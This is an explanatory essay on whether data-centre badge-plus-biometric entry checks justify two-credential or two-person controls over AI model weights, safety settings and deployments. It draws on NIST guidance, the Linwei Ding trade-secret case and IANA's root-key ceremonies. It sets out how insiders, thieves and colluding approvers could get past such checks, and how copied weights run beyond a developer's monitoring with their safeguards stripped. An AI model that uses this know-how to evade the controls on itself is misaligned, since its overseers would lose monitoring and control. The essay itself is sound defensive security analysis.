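# Two credentials or two people: applying data-centre entrance checks to AI model weights and safety settings

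## The question and the terms it depends on

Data centres house the computers that run AI models, and the more secure ones often check each person at the door in two ways. An engineer holds a badge to a reader, then faces a camera that compares her face with a stored scan, and the door opens only if both match. Oracle's *Access Control*, which sets requirements for the data-centre space the company occupies, calls this "dual authentication" and gives a badge plus a biometric reading (a measurement of the body, such as a face or a fingerprint) as the preferred pair.

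Suppose the same engineer, now inside, asks for a copy of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The check at the door established who she is, but not whether she should have the file or whether anyone else knows she asked for it. Before the copy starts, her employer could require her to prove her identity again with two credentials, require a colleague to agree, or both. The door check looks like a precedent for such rules. The question is whether it is a good one, and whether it supports requiring two credentials or two people.

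### Weights, safety settings and deployments

A language model is a very large calculation. Training adjusts billions of numbers in that calculation until the results are useful. The final numbers are the model's weights, which the developer stores in files. RAND (2024), an American research institute, studied how AI companies could protect these files and found that the leading models' weights took up terabytes. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). These figures are old, as are the models, but the gap matters because anyone who copies the files avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. A thief would also need the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), but RAND considers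 it harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might be able to work it out from them.

While a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and, if necessary, switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy running elsewhere. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an account of the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, says the reason for guarding weights is that thieves could run the model on outside hardware, beyond the company's monitoring. Security staff can cancel a lost badge because the door reader checks every badge against a list they control, but nobody can cancel a copied file, because it works without any such check.

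RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Its references point to a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. It is easier to observe what people do with weights when developers publish them on purpose. The European think tank CFG reports that copies of such models spread quickly, and that Hugging Face, a site where people share models, carries thousands of versions with every guardrail deliberately removed. This is good evidence that a model's built-in safeguards do not last long once other people have its weights, but weak evidence about how far stolen weights would spread, because a thief might prefer to keep the copy private.

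Safety settings are a different sort of thing. They are the changeable parts of a deployed system that limit what it does:

- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each conversation;
- misuse classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block some of them;
- the thresholds that fix how suspicious a request must look before a classifier acts;
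- the monitoring rules that determine which traffic the developer keeps and reviews.

Two products from June 2026 show how much can depend on safety settings. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to collect the model's answers to train a competitor. When they found one, a weaker model answered instead. In Mythos, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also chose to tune the classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they triggered on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released that November,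 with one underlying model and strong safeguards on Fable.

So an employee could do serious damage without copying the weights. If someone quietly gave an ordinary customer's account the Mythos configuration, that customer would have a far more dangerous product. A thief who copies the weights, meanwhile, has no need to change the safety settings, because the classifiers are separate systems and are not copied with them. Training does build some caution into the weights, but CFG reports that getting round it takes little expertise or money.

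A deployment change alters which model runs, where it runs or who can use it. Examples include releasing a new version, withdrawing an old one and suspending access, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the launch before restoring it. Deployment changes and settings changes can overlap. When Anthropic exempts a vetted customer from certain classifiers, as its 2025 account describes, it changes both what the system will do and for whom. A developer can reverse either kind of change, unlike a leak of weights, but it cannot take back what the model told people in the meantime.

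### Who someone is, and what they may do

Much of the confusion about "two checks" comes from terms that sound alike. The *Glossary* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines on government login systems distinguishes them. Authentication is the process by which people show that they hold a particular account, by proving that they possess and control one or more authenticators. An authenticator is what they use to prove this, such as a password or a security key (a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge).

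Authorization is the decision to grant access, which software usually makes by checking a person's attributes, such as her job. When an engineer logs in, the system authenticates her. It then authorizes her to read the weights if her team is allowed to. A company can authenticate people flawlessly but authorize them badly, for instance by correctly identifying an engineer but still giving her access she should have lost when she changed teams.

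In ordinary speech, a "credential" can be a badge or a password. NIST uses the word more narrowly, for the record that ties a person's identity to an authenticator. People who say a door needs two credentials are using the ordinary sense, and mean what NIST would call two authenticators.

NIST sorts authenticators into three kinds, which it calls factors: something you know, something you have and something you are. Two authenticators of the same kind count as one factor. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* gives the example of a PIN and a password, which are both things you know. The rule exists because the same attack can capture both. If the engineer's employer makes her type two passwords, an attacker who lures her to a counterfeit login page gets both when she enters them. A badge and a face are different factors, so a stranger who picks up her badge in the car park would still have to pass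 the face check.

By NIST's definition, a single object can provide two factors, as a security key with a built-in fingerprint reader does. NIST accepts a face or fingerprint only alongside a physical authenticator, a requirement that the badge and face scan at the door would meet. Checking one person by two different factors is usually called two-factor authentication, and dual authentication means the same thing.

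Checking two factors still involves only one person. Suppose a competitor is paying the engineer to take the weights. The badge and face checks would both correctly identify her, and a third factor would only confirm her identity again. Security specialists call her an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice, under pressure or by mistake.

In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) set out three levels of assurance, which they say protect against the theft of credentials but are not meant to protect against a user who willingly gives them away. They add that very few technical controls can detect or prevent that kind of collusion. The highest level requires two distinct factors, one of them a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device, but both factors prove the identity of one person. The guideline covers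 logins over a network and expressly excludes physical entry to buildings. Applying its vocabulary to doors still seems harmless here, because the difference between a stolen badge and a dishonest employee is the same in a corridor as on a network.

Two-person approval can also be mistaken for two-factor authentication. If two colleagues each type a password to release a file, two people have approved the release, but each has used only one factor. An attacker who phished both passwords could release the file. A company can increase the number of people or the number of factors without changing the other.

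### The argument from the door

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" over advanced AI systems and compared this to the most secure vaults, which need two people with two keys. Anthropic wanted this control on every system used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Under the design it described, nobody has standing access to the critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, for a limited time, and give a business reason.

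That comparison starts from a vault, and the vault already has two people in it. The data-centre door has one. An argument that begins at the door therefore has to get from two credentials to two people somewhere along the way, and it helps to write the steps out:

1. A door that opens only to two kinds of credential stops an intruder who holds just one of them.
2. Access to model weights, and changes to safety settings or deployments, can also fail through a single credential or a single person.
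3. A second approver does for such a request what a second credential does for a door.
4. The two checks fail independently of each other.

An AI developer should require two checks before anyone can access the weights, change the safety settings or alter a deployment.

The opening premise is about intruders. It covers the stranger with the engineer's badge but not the engineer herself. The premise about weights and settings is broader because it covers the failure of one credential, such as a stolen password, or of one person, such as a bribed or careless employee. Anthropic's 2025 list of the attacks it prepared for includes both credential theft by phishing and the coercion of employees into helping an attacker.

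The third premise compares a second approver with a second credential at the door. A second approver is a person other than the requester who must agree before the system acts. A second credential is useful because it adds an obstacle that someone holding the first has not already cleared. According to the premise, a colleague's approval adds the same sort of obstacle, even though a scanner compares a face with a stored record and a colleague reads a request and decides whether to approve it.

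How much protection a second check adds depends on whether the two checks fail independently. Suppose an attack has a chance *p* of getting past the first check and a chance *q* of getting past the second. If the checks fail independently, the chance of getting past both is *p* × *q*. With invented figures of 1 in 100 for each, that is 1 in 10,000. In general, the chance is *p* multiplied by the chance that the second check fails *given that the first already has*. If whatever defeated the first check also defeats the second, that conditional chance is 1, so the chance of getting past both is still 1 in 100 and the developer has an extra step to maintain. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It would happen, for example, if an attacker controlled the one system that handles both checks.

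"Two checks" in the conclusion can mean two things, and the premises do not support them equally. On one reading, the developer asks the same person for two credentials before she touches the weights or the settings, just as the data-centre door does before she enters. This reading needs the observation about intruders at doors, the point that a single stolen credential can expose weights or settings, and independence between the two authenticators. It does not need the claim that approvers resemble credentials, because it involves no approver. It also does not stop a bribed engineer, who can pass both checks with her own badge and face.

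On the other reading, the developer asks for two approvers, one of whom is the requester. The fact about doors doesn't directly support this, because it concerns the credentials of one person. The argument depends instead on the point that a single person can be the failure, and on the claim that an approver is like a credential. Only that claim extends the argument from the door to a second person. Independence also has to hold for more things, namely the two people's accounts, devices, judgement and loyalties.

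A developer can apply both readings at once. In 2025, Anthropic described a control on access to its weights that requires an employee to authenticate with a physical security key and also get authorization from a second party. The key makes it harder for a stranger to pose as the employee, and the second party checks requests that do come from her.

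## Two credentials for one person: what a data-centre entrance checks

The first premise of the argument from the door is that a door requiring two kinds of credential stops an intruder who holds only one. That depends on what happens in the few seconds between the engineer reaching the door and the lock opening, and on who else walks through.

### From the badge to the log entry

The engineer first holds her badge to the reader. Some badges transmit a fixed number, which a thief with the right equipment can copy onto a blank card. Better badges contain a secret cryptographic key. The reader sends the badge a random challenge, and the badge replies with a result that only its key could produce, so a thief who overhears one reply can't use it to answer the next challenge. *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* (Ferraiolo, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) explains how US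 federal buildings should use the government's staff cards, and rules out the method that only reads an identifier from the card because it gives little or no confidence in who is holding the card.

The system then looks up the holder and checks that the badge is still valid. If the system works from a stored list of valid cards, a cancelled card keeps opening doors until the list refreshes. The system must also check whether this person may use this door, which is called authorization. Ferraiolo and colleagues stress that a successful reading verifies only the cardholder's identity, and their guidelines don't cover the decision to admit her.

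Next the engineer looks into a camera. Software turns the image into a template, a set of numbers that describes her face, and compares it with the template the company stored when it enrolled her. Two pictures of one face never produce identical numbers, so the software scores their similarity and accepts any score above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more employees. The false-match rate is the proportion of strangers' attempts that the software accepts.

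The badge makes this comparison far more reliable, because the software checks the face against only the badge owner's template. If the false-match rate is 1 in 10,000, a stranger holding the engineer's badge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing as her. Without badges, the software would have to compare every face with everyone on file. With 1,000 people on file and the same independent risk in each comparison, a stranger would match at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 1 in 10.

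If both checks succeed, the lock releases for a few seconds and the system logs the badge, the door and the time. The checks depend on honest enrolment. Someone in the badge office who stored his own face under the engineer's name could walk in with her badge, even with both readers working correctly.

### Which doors, and how many factors

Oracle requires at least three layers of security to enter any area it occupies. It wants dual authentication on every door to the security corridor and on each room, including storage rooms, the loading-dock entrance and the meet-me rooms, where network companies connect their cables. Without this check at the loading dock, an intruder could easily bypass a well-protected front door.

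If the preferred combination of badge and biometric is unavailable, a company may temporarily use a badge with a PIN. It needs a fallback because scanners break and, as Ferraiolo and colleagues note, some people cannot give usable fingerprints.

*Data Center Security Principles*, a 2026 guide from the Security Industry Association, says that no single measure should be the only protection and that later layers should make up for the weaknesses of earlier ones. Three doors with identical face readers do this badly. A stranger who looks enough like the engineer to get through the first door will probably get through the other two, because all three compare the same two faces. A fence, a guard and a face scan are more useful together because they fail for different reasons.

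For federal buildings, Ferraiolo and colleagues set a minimum number of factors that rises with the sensitivity of the area: one for "controlled" areas, two for "limited" areas and three for "exclusion" areas. A card, a PIN and a fingerprint together could meet the highest requirement. Oracle's two factors would be enough for a limited area but not for an exclusion area, although the guidelines do not bind a private company.

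As the room becomes more sensitive, the scale requires more proof of identity from the same person. It does not require a second person even at the highest level, so it offers no precedent for two approvers. The reason may only be that the document covers identification and refers agencies elsewhere for advice on authorization and on protecting the area itself.

### One person for each opening

An intruder without credentials can get past the badge reader and camera by following the engineer in before the door closes. Security staff call this tailgating. It often needs no trickery, because people hold doors open for each other, especially for someone carrying a box. The first premise depends on each successful check admitting only one person.

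A company can enforce this with an access control vestibule, or mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors. The engineer goes through the outer door, which has to close before the inner one can open. If somebody has followed her in, both are shut in the vestibule, and a sensor or a guard can keep the inner door closed.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would require a vestibule at every entrance and exit of a "Red Zone", a physically hardened area that must contain every system with network access to the protected models (requirement PE-3(8)). SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the term RAND's 2024 study uses for security that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state attackers. The standard is a preliminary draft, so it is evidence of what specialists think such a site would need, not of what AI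 developers have built.

The draft also calls for multi-factor authentication and anti-tailgating sensors in these vestibules to prevent people from sharing credentials. Whether this works depends on which factors the door checks. A vestibule can ensure that only one person enters at a time, but if the door takes a badge and a PIN, that person could be a friend who has borrowed an engineer's badge and learned her PIN.

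Two people can also get in on one badge if the first goes through and hands it back to the second. A rule in the door software, called anti-passback, prevents this by refusing a badge that has already been used to enter until a reader records it leaving. The building therefore needs readers at its exits as well.

Anti-passback is more important when the company has fallen back on PINs, because the second person would fail a face scan anyway. It can also expose some tailgating. If an employee follows a colleague in without using her own badge, the system has no record of her entry and can raise an alarm when she badges out. An intruder with no badge could avoid the alarm by following someone out too.

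### A hundred lost badges

When an entrance admits only one person at a time, an example can show how much the second credential adds. Suppose employees lose 100 badges, and a different stranger finds each one and tries the door once before the company cancels the badge. With only a badge reader, all 100 strangers would get in. With a second check, the expected number who get in is 100 times the chance that a stranger passes that check.

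A reasonable false-match rate to use for the face scan is 1 in 10,000. *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, published by Biometric Update, reported that a draft of NIST's login guidelines lowered the maximum permitted rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. NIST wrote the limit for logins over a network, so it is a benchmark here, not a measurement of any real door. If 100 badges are lost and misused, the expected number of strangers who get in is 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01. The same thing would have to happen to the company about 100 times before it could expect one stranger to get in.

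If the fallback PIN has six digits, the shortest length Ferraiolo and colleagues allow on federal cards, there are a million possible PINs. If 100 strangers each make one random guess, the expected number of entries is 100 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001.

On these figures, the fallback is a hundred times better than the face scan against a stranger who has to guess the PIN. A thief may not have to guess, because he can watch the engineer type her PIN before he takes her badge. She might also have chosen her birthday, or told a colleague the number so that he could fetch something for her. A PIN is as easy to pass on as a badge. A face is not, so biometrics make the card non-transferable, which Ferraiolo and colleagues give as an advantage.

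The false-match rate measures how often the face scan accepts strangers who show the camera their own faces. It does not cover a thief who holds up a photograph of the engineer or wears a mask of her. FaceTec, which sells face-recognition software, quoted a draft of the NIST login guidelines under which a system should accept less than 15% of such fakes in testing. FaceTec wanted the limit set at zero. The company has a commercial interest, but a system with a low false-match rate can still accept fakes, and that risk is greater at an unattended door than at one with a guard beside the camera.

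The table applies the same calculation to several kinds of visitor. Each row assumes that 100 people with working badges each try to enter once.

| Who tries the door | Second check | Chance of passing it | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger showing his own face | Face scan | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Stranger guessing at random | Six-digit PIN | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Thief who has watched the holder type | PIN | Certain | 100 |
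| Thief with a fake of the holder's face | Face scan, at the draft's limit | Up to 15 in 100 | Up to 15 |
| Authorized holder who means harm | Face scan or PIN | Nearly certain | Nearly 100 |

The first premise is close to true for a stranger who picks up a badge in the car park. It is weaker for a thief who prepares, because he may also obtain the second credential or a good imitation of it.

Better equipment does not help against someone who is authorized to enter but misuses that access. A more accurate face scanner turns away fewer employees by mistake, so it is slightly more likely to admit a dishonest engineer with valid credentials.

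### The badge that stayed in America

The criminal case against Google engineer Linwei Ding involved both theft by an authorized person and a badge used by someone other than its owner. Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his American office building on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this to make it look as if he was working from the office. Google's investigators discovered the badge use around 29 December by watching camera footage from the entrance.

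According to the indictment, Google's front entrances required a badge. A working face scan would have stopped the colleague from using Ding's badge. A PIN probably would not have, because Ding could have shared it.

The false scans also undermined another safeguard. Google compared where employees used their badges with where they logged in, and alerted its security team if someone seemed to be in two places at once. This comparison relies on the badge being where its owner is. With Ding's badge in use in the United States, a login from China should have raised an alert, but one disguised as coming from the United States would have matched the badge record.

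A biometric check at the door would have done little to prevent the theft. According to the indictment, the main series of uploads ran from May 2022 to May 2023, ending seven months before the false scans. Ding's job gave him authorized access to the confidential material. He copied it into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account. Google already required two-factor authentication on work accounts, but Ding could pass both checks because he himself was using his account.

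An accurate door record might have made Google suspicious a little sooner. Google had noticed some newer uploads, from 2 December. On 8 December, the date of the last false scan, Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google did not search his earlier network activity until about three weeks later, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up.

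The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and the indictment dates his resignation to 26 December. Closer questioning on the 8th might therefore have prevented that download, though the files had already left Google's network. It is also far from certain that a face scan would have prompted such questioning, because it would have left Ding with no recorded office visits on those three days, and an engineer who has not come in may simply be working at home.

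A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but he let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria then sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing by October (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

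The convictions do not establish what happened at the entrance, because the badge scans were not among the charges and the Department of Justice does not mention them in its summary of the trial evidence. The stolen secrets concerned chips and data-centre software, not model weights. The case is still relevant to weights because Ding took files he was allowed to use, over a network where he had proved his identity.

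### Purpose, and what happens inside

If Google had installed face scanners beside its badge readers, put both in vestibules and turned on anti-passback, its security staff would have had a reliable list of who was in the building, but they would not have known why each person had come.

Suppose two technicians have permission to enter a computer hall. One is there to replace a failed drive, and the other plans to steal a working one. Each shows a valid badge and his own face, and the system logs both entries in the same way, because the badge and face readers don't check why someone is entering. The company could require a work order before opening the door, but someone would then have to decide whether the order was genuine and whether the job needed doing.

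The check at the door also ends once the technician is inside. He could do the job he came for and then spend ten minutes at another rack. The guidelines by Ferraiolo and colleagues exclude monitoring away from the access points. Companies can add cameras, locked cabinets and searches on the way out. For Red Zones, Thiergart and colleagues separately require two authorized people to be present at all times.

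These measures protect a room, but an engineer whose job includes working with the weights may be able to request a copy from her desk over the company network. The vestibule would then have no record of her.

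## Two people for one act: what a two-person rule checks

An engineer who requests a copy of the weights over the network doesn't pass through the data-centre door, so her employer may ask a colleague to approve the request instead. The comparison with entrance checks relies on this approval being equivalent to a second credential. That depends on what the colleague checks and which attacks each control stops.

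### The standard rule and its exceptions

NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for government systems that others may also use. Control AC-3(2) requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that it selects. A privileged command is one that ordinary users may not give, such as an instruction to erase a backup. Under dual authorization, the system carries out a selected command or action only after two authorized people approve it.

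The control's stated aim is to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST lists it under access control, which covers what people may do in a computer system, and puts identification and authentication in a separate family of controls. A colleague who reads the engineer's request can object to the action requested, such as sending the weights to an outside storage account.

Two insiders could defeat the rule by approving each other's requests. NIST therefore advises organizations to consider rotating the duty, so that the same two people are not always paired.

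NIST also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. An operator who has to close a valve on a leaking chemical tank should not have to find a colleague first. *AC 3(2)*, a reference page from the security software company Tenable, gives an earlier wording under which organizations do not require dual authorization in such cases. Under the newer wording, organizations have to weigh the danger of delay against the risk that a dishonest insider could invent an emergency to avoid the second approval.

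NIST has a separate control for emergencies, AC-3(10). It lets people in named roles override the automated checks under conditions set in advance, and the system records each use. This is a form of emergency access, a logged route by which one person may act alone when waiting would do harm. Security experts told RAND that certain staff, for instance in legal departments, may hold "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys. RAND was particularly concerned about such access because it bypasses many other defences. If one person can use the emergency route unnoticed, an attacker has little reason to attempt the two-person route.

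### Approving, watching and dividing the work

Under dual authorization, the second person's part can end once she has approved the request, but two-person integrity requires two authorized people to be present throughout. When a technician replaces a failed drive under dual authorization, a colleague approves the job from her desk and he works at the rack alone. With two-person integrity, she stands beside him and can see whether he pulls out the right drive. A half-hour job then takes an hour of staff time, whereas reading and approving a request might take her two minutes.

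Escorting also puts two people in a room, but only one of them is cleared for it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would let only staff at the highest of five clearance levels enter its hardened Red Zones unescorted. Everyone else, including staff one level down, would need someone from the top level beside them continuously. An escort can stop a visiting electrician from touching the wrong machine, but the electrician offers little protection against a dishonest escort because he probably would not recognize a theft. On the natural reading of the draft, he also does not count towards its two-person minimum, so his visit would take up two cleared employees.

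Separation of duties divides a job into parts and gives them to different people. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* gives the example that security staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. Under this split, an administrator who secretly grants himself access to the weights cannot erase the record of it. But he can still grant the access alone, which dual authorization would prevent.

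Thiergart and colleagues give two ways to enforce dual authorization for work on protected models: approval software and split knowledge, which divides a secret so that nobody holds all of it. Anyone who can change the approval software may be able to remove the two-person rule. If the company instead encrypts the weights and splits the key, nobody can decrypt them until enough people contribute their parts.

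Cutting the key in half would be a poor way to split it, because each holder would know half the key and have less left to guess. A better method uses geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each custodian one point on it. One custodian learns that the line has height 10 at *x* = 1, and another that it has height 13 at *x* = 2. Together they can work out that it rises by 3 at each step, so it must cross the axis at 10 − 3 = 7. Either of them alone could draw a line from her point to any height on the axis, so her point does not reveal the key. (Real schemes use a finite number system, which makes this exactly true.)

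The company can hand out any number of points on the line, and any two will recover the key. To require five people, it uses a curve that takes five points to determine. The protection ends when the holders combine their parts, because the whole key then exists on a machine, and whoever controls that machine may be able to copy it.

### Two approvers from a larger group

A rule that needs two particular people fails whenever either is asleep, ill or on a plane. If each is reachable 90% of the time, and their absences are independent, both are reachable only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Organizations can avoid most of these failures by accepting any *m* approvers from a group of *n*, an arrangement called *m*-of-*n* approval.

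With a group of five, a two-person rule fails only if nobody or just one person is reachable. The chance of that is 0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00046, so 2-of-5 approval works about 99.95% of the time.

A larger group also gives an attacker more people to recruit. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief (an invented figure). The table compares the chance that enough members can be reached to approve a legitimate request with the chance that enough are corrupt to approve a theft.

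| Rule | Enough people reachable | Enough people corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 7 | 99.98% | About 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | About 1 in 480 million |

Moving from 2-of-2 to 2-of-5 makes corruption about ten times as likely, because five people form ten possible pairs. A 3-of-7 rule does better than 2-of-5 on both measures, but every request needs three people. The last figure is not very reliable, because colleagues may share a grievance or come under pressure from the same government, and their absences also coincide at Christmas.

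One of the two approvers is often the requester herself, so she needs only one of the other four, and at least one of them is reachable 99.99% of the time. But if she is dishonest, she also has four colleagues to try. The chance that at least one would help her is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, compared with 1% if she had a single fixed approver. Rotation can remove this advantage if the system assigns the approver. The chance that any particular request goes to a corrupt colleague is then 1% again, and each failed attempt shows an honest colleague what she is trying to do.

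### Six threats and three controls

The next table compares dual authentication with the two kinds of two-person rule, assuming that the company uses each control alone. In the table, dual authorization counts the requester as one of the two approvers. Two-person integrity means that staff can perform the act only inside a guarded room, where each of the two people can see what the other is doing.

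| Threat | Dual authentication | Dual authorization | Two-person integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stolen credential | Stops it | Helps | Stops it |
| Fully taken-over account | No help | Helps | Stops it |
| Malicious insider | No help | Helps | Helps |
| Coerced insider | No help | Helps | Helps |
| Honest mistake | No help | Helps | Helps |
| Two colluding insiders | No help | No help | No help |

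A thief who has stolen only the engineer's password cannot pass a check that also requires her security key. Under dual authorization alone, the password lets him make a request in her name. He cannot approve it himself, but her colleague may believe it came from her and approve it. Under two-person integrity, he would have to work in person beside someone expecting the engineer. That should stop him if the staff know each other, but it is less likely to at a company that hires new people every week.

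**A fully taken-over account.** The attacker has put malicious software on the engineer's laptop. He waits until she has logged in with both factors and then sends commands as her, so dual authentication does not stop him. He still needs a colleague's approval, but he is better placed to get it than the password thief because he can read the engineer's messages and copy the way she writes. He cannot enter the guarded room through her laptop.

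If the engineer is a malicious insider, she passes both authentication checks as herself. A colleague can refuse a request that has no business purpose, but she knows how to make a request look plausible, and once it is approved nobody watches what she does with the access. Two-person integrity covers that gap only if the person watching her understands the work, because to anyone else a command that copies a file looks much like any other command.

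**A coerced insider.** Someone threatening the engineer's family can make her use her own badge and face. A two-person rule helps here as it does against a willing insider. It also gives people less reason to threaten her, since she can truthfully say that she cannot act alone. In the guarded room, a colleague might notice that she is frightened, though a determined coercer could threaten both of them.

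Two-factor login does not prevent honest mistakes, because it checks only who is logging in. An approver can catch an error that appears in the request, such as the wrong model version, but not a command mistyped after approval. A second person in the room might catch the typing error. Neither will catch a misunderstanding they share with the person doing the work.

A two-person rule on its own does not stop two colluding insiders if they are the two people it requires. Both can authenticate, and they can approve each other's requests or stand guard for each other. Rotation makes it harder for them to serve together, and a three-person rule would require them to recruit someone else.

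On this comparison, a second approver is not a substitute for a second credential. The credential helps against only one of the six threats, but it helps more there than the approver does. The approver gives some protection against four of the others, where the credential gives none. A developer worried about both stolen passwords and dishonest staff therefore needs both controls, and cannot use the success of one to justify the other.

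### Rooms that need two people

Plans for high-security AI sites already combine the two checks, as the draft standard does with its multi-factor vestibules and two-person Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person rules particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries. RAND's list of physical measures for its highest security level includes "supervised access for everyone", which would cover even the most trusted employees.

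A better working example comes from the people who guard one of the internet's most important cryptographic keys. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, contracts this work to an affiliate, which publishes its rules under the name IANA. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires multi-factor authentication for entry to every layer of the facility. Only in areas where staff carry out cryptographic operations must the operator also enforce "dual access control", meaning that two people are needed to enter, and monitor that two remain inside.

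### The internet's root key

When someone types a web address, the domain name system finds the numerical address of the right computer. A forged answer could send the user to a counterfeit site, so many operators sign their answers cryptographically. Each level's signatures confirm the keys of the level below. The root zone's key signing key, or KSK, is at the top, and software around the world is set up to trust it. Anyone who stole the private half of this key could make forged root keys look genuine.

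IANA keeps the private key at two facilities, in tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, which can sign with the key without revealing it. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, staff and outside representatives usually meet four times a year to sign the working keys that will protect the root zone for the next three months. They must pass a series of barriers to reach the device.

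| Barrier | Who must take part |
|---|---|
| Outer areas | One authorized member of staff |
| Ceremony room | An internal witness, with the ceremony administrator or a system administrator |
| Safe room, a cage inside the ceremony room | The ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Equipment safe, which holds the signing device | A safe controller who knows the combination |
| Credentials safe, which holds the deposit boxes | A different safe controller |
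| Each deposit box | The ceremony administrator and the crypto officer whose box it is, each with a key |
| Signing device | Any three of seven crypto officers, with their smartcards |

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets the minimum attendance for a signing at nine: one ceremony administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, three crypto officers and one system administrator. The second witness is there partly because the two-person rule applies to the cage and the room outside it at the same time. When the ceremony administrator and one witness enter the cage, the other witness and the system administrator can stay outside, so nobody is alone in either room. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds more people, including a second ceremony administrator and an outside auditor. IANA also tries to have a fourth crypto officer present in case one of the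 three cannot finish.

The rules also specify which two people may enter. Two witnesses cannot enter the ceremony room without someone else. The safe controllers know the combinations but need an escort to reach the safes, and the administrator and witness who escort them do not know the combinations. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025) applies the same idea to the door system. The administrator and witness escort a newly authorized person to have her card set up, but neither may hold the codes for programming it. Only the system administrator can program the card, and he cannot reach the equipment without them. These rules add separation of duties to two-person integrity, so a corrupt pair would also need to hold the right two jobs.

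The crypto officers come from the internet's technical community and do not work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each officer's deposit box holds a smartcard. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three officers to insert their cards one at a time to activate the device, and enough of them to stay while it is active. It also sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344, and because the policy is public, the PIN adds no protection as a second factor. The protection comes from needing three separate people, whose cards stay locked in boxes between ceremonies.

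The people in the room also have specific things to check. The administrator follows a written script, and the witness records any departure from it. Before the device signs anything, the participants verify that the file of keys is the one they were meant to receive. They can telephone a known representative of the organization that sent it, who reads out the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, or they can use software to trace the file back to the previous one. A witness with a script is much better able to check the work than a colleague watching an engineer write new code, because the witness knows what should happen next.

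Misusing the key by the normal route would take at least seven people: the administrator, a witness, both safe controllers and three crypto officers. They would also have to deal with the outside monitoring, since IANA treats any entry without prior authorization as an intrusion.

Fewer people are needed if they drill open the boxes that hold the cards. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers what happens when too few crypto officers can attend. Staff postpone the ceremony if there is time before the current signatures expire, or ask the officers to send their keys. Otherwise they film the event and drill the boxes open. On paper, then, four insiders with a drill could reach the cards without the officers' consent. They would have trouble hiding it, because they would leave behind damaged boxes and torn tamper-evident bags. The boxes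 therefore do more to prevent secret use of the key than to prevent all use of it. Similarly, the doors have mechanical locks for emergencies, but using the emergency keys must always set off an alarm.

IANA uses split knowledge for its backups. For one of its two types of device, a recovery key encrypts the backup copies of the root key. Seven more outsiders each hold a share of the recovery key, and any five can reconstruct it. No person or organization may hold the whole recovery key while it is in use. Five dishonest holders would still need a copy of the encrypted backup, which is in the equipment safe behind the two-person rooms.

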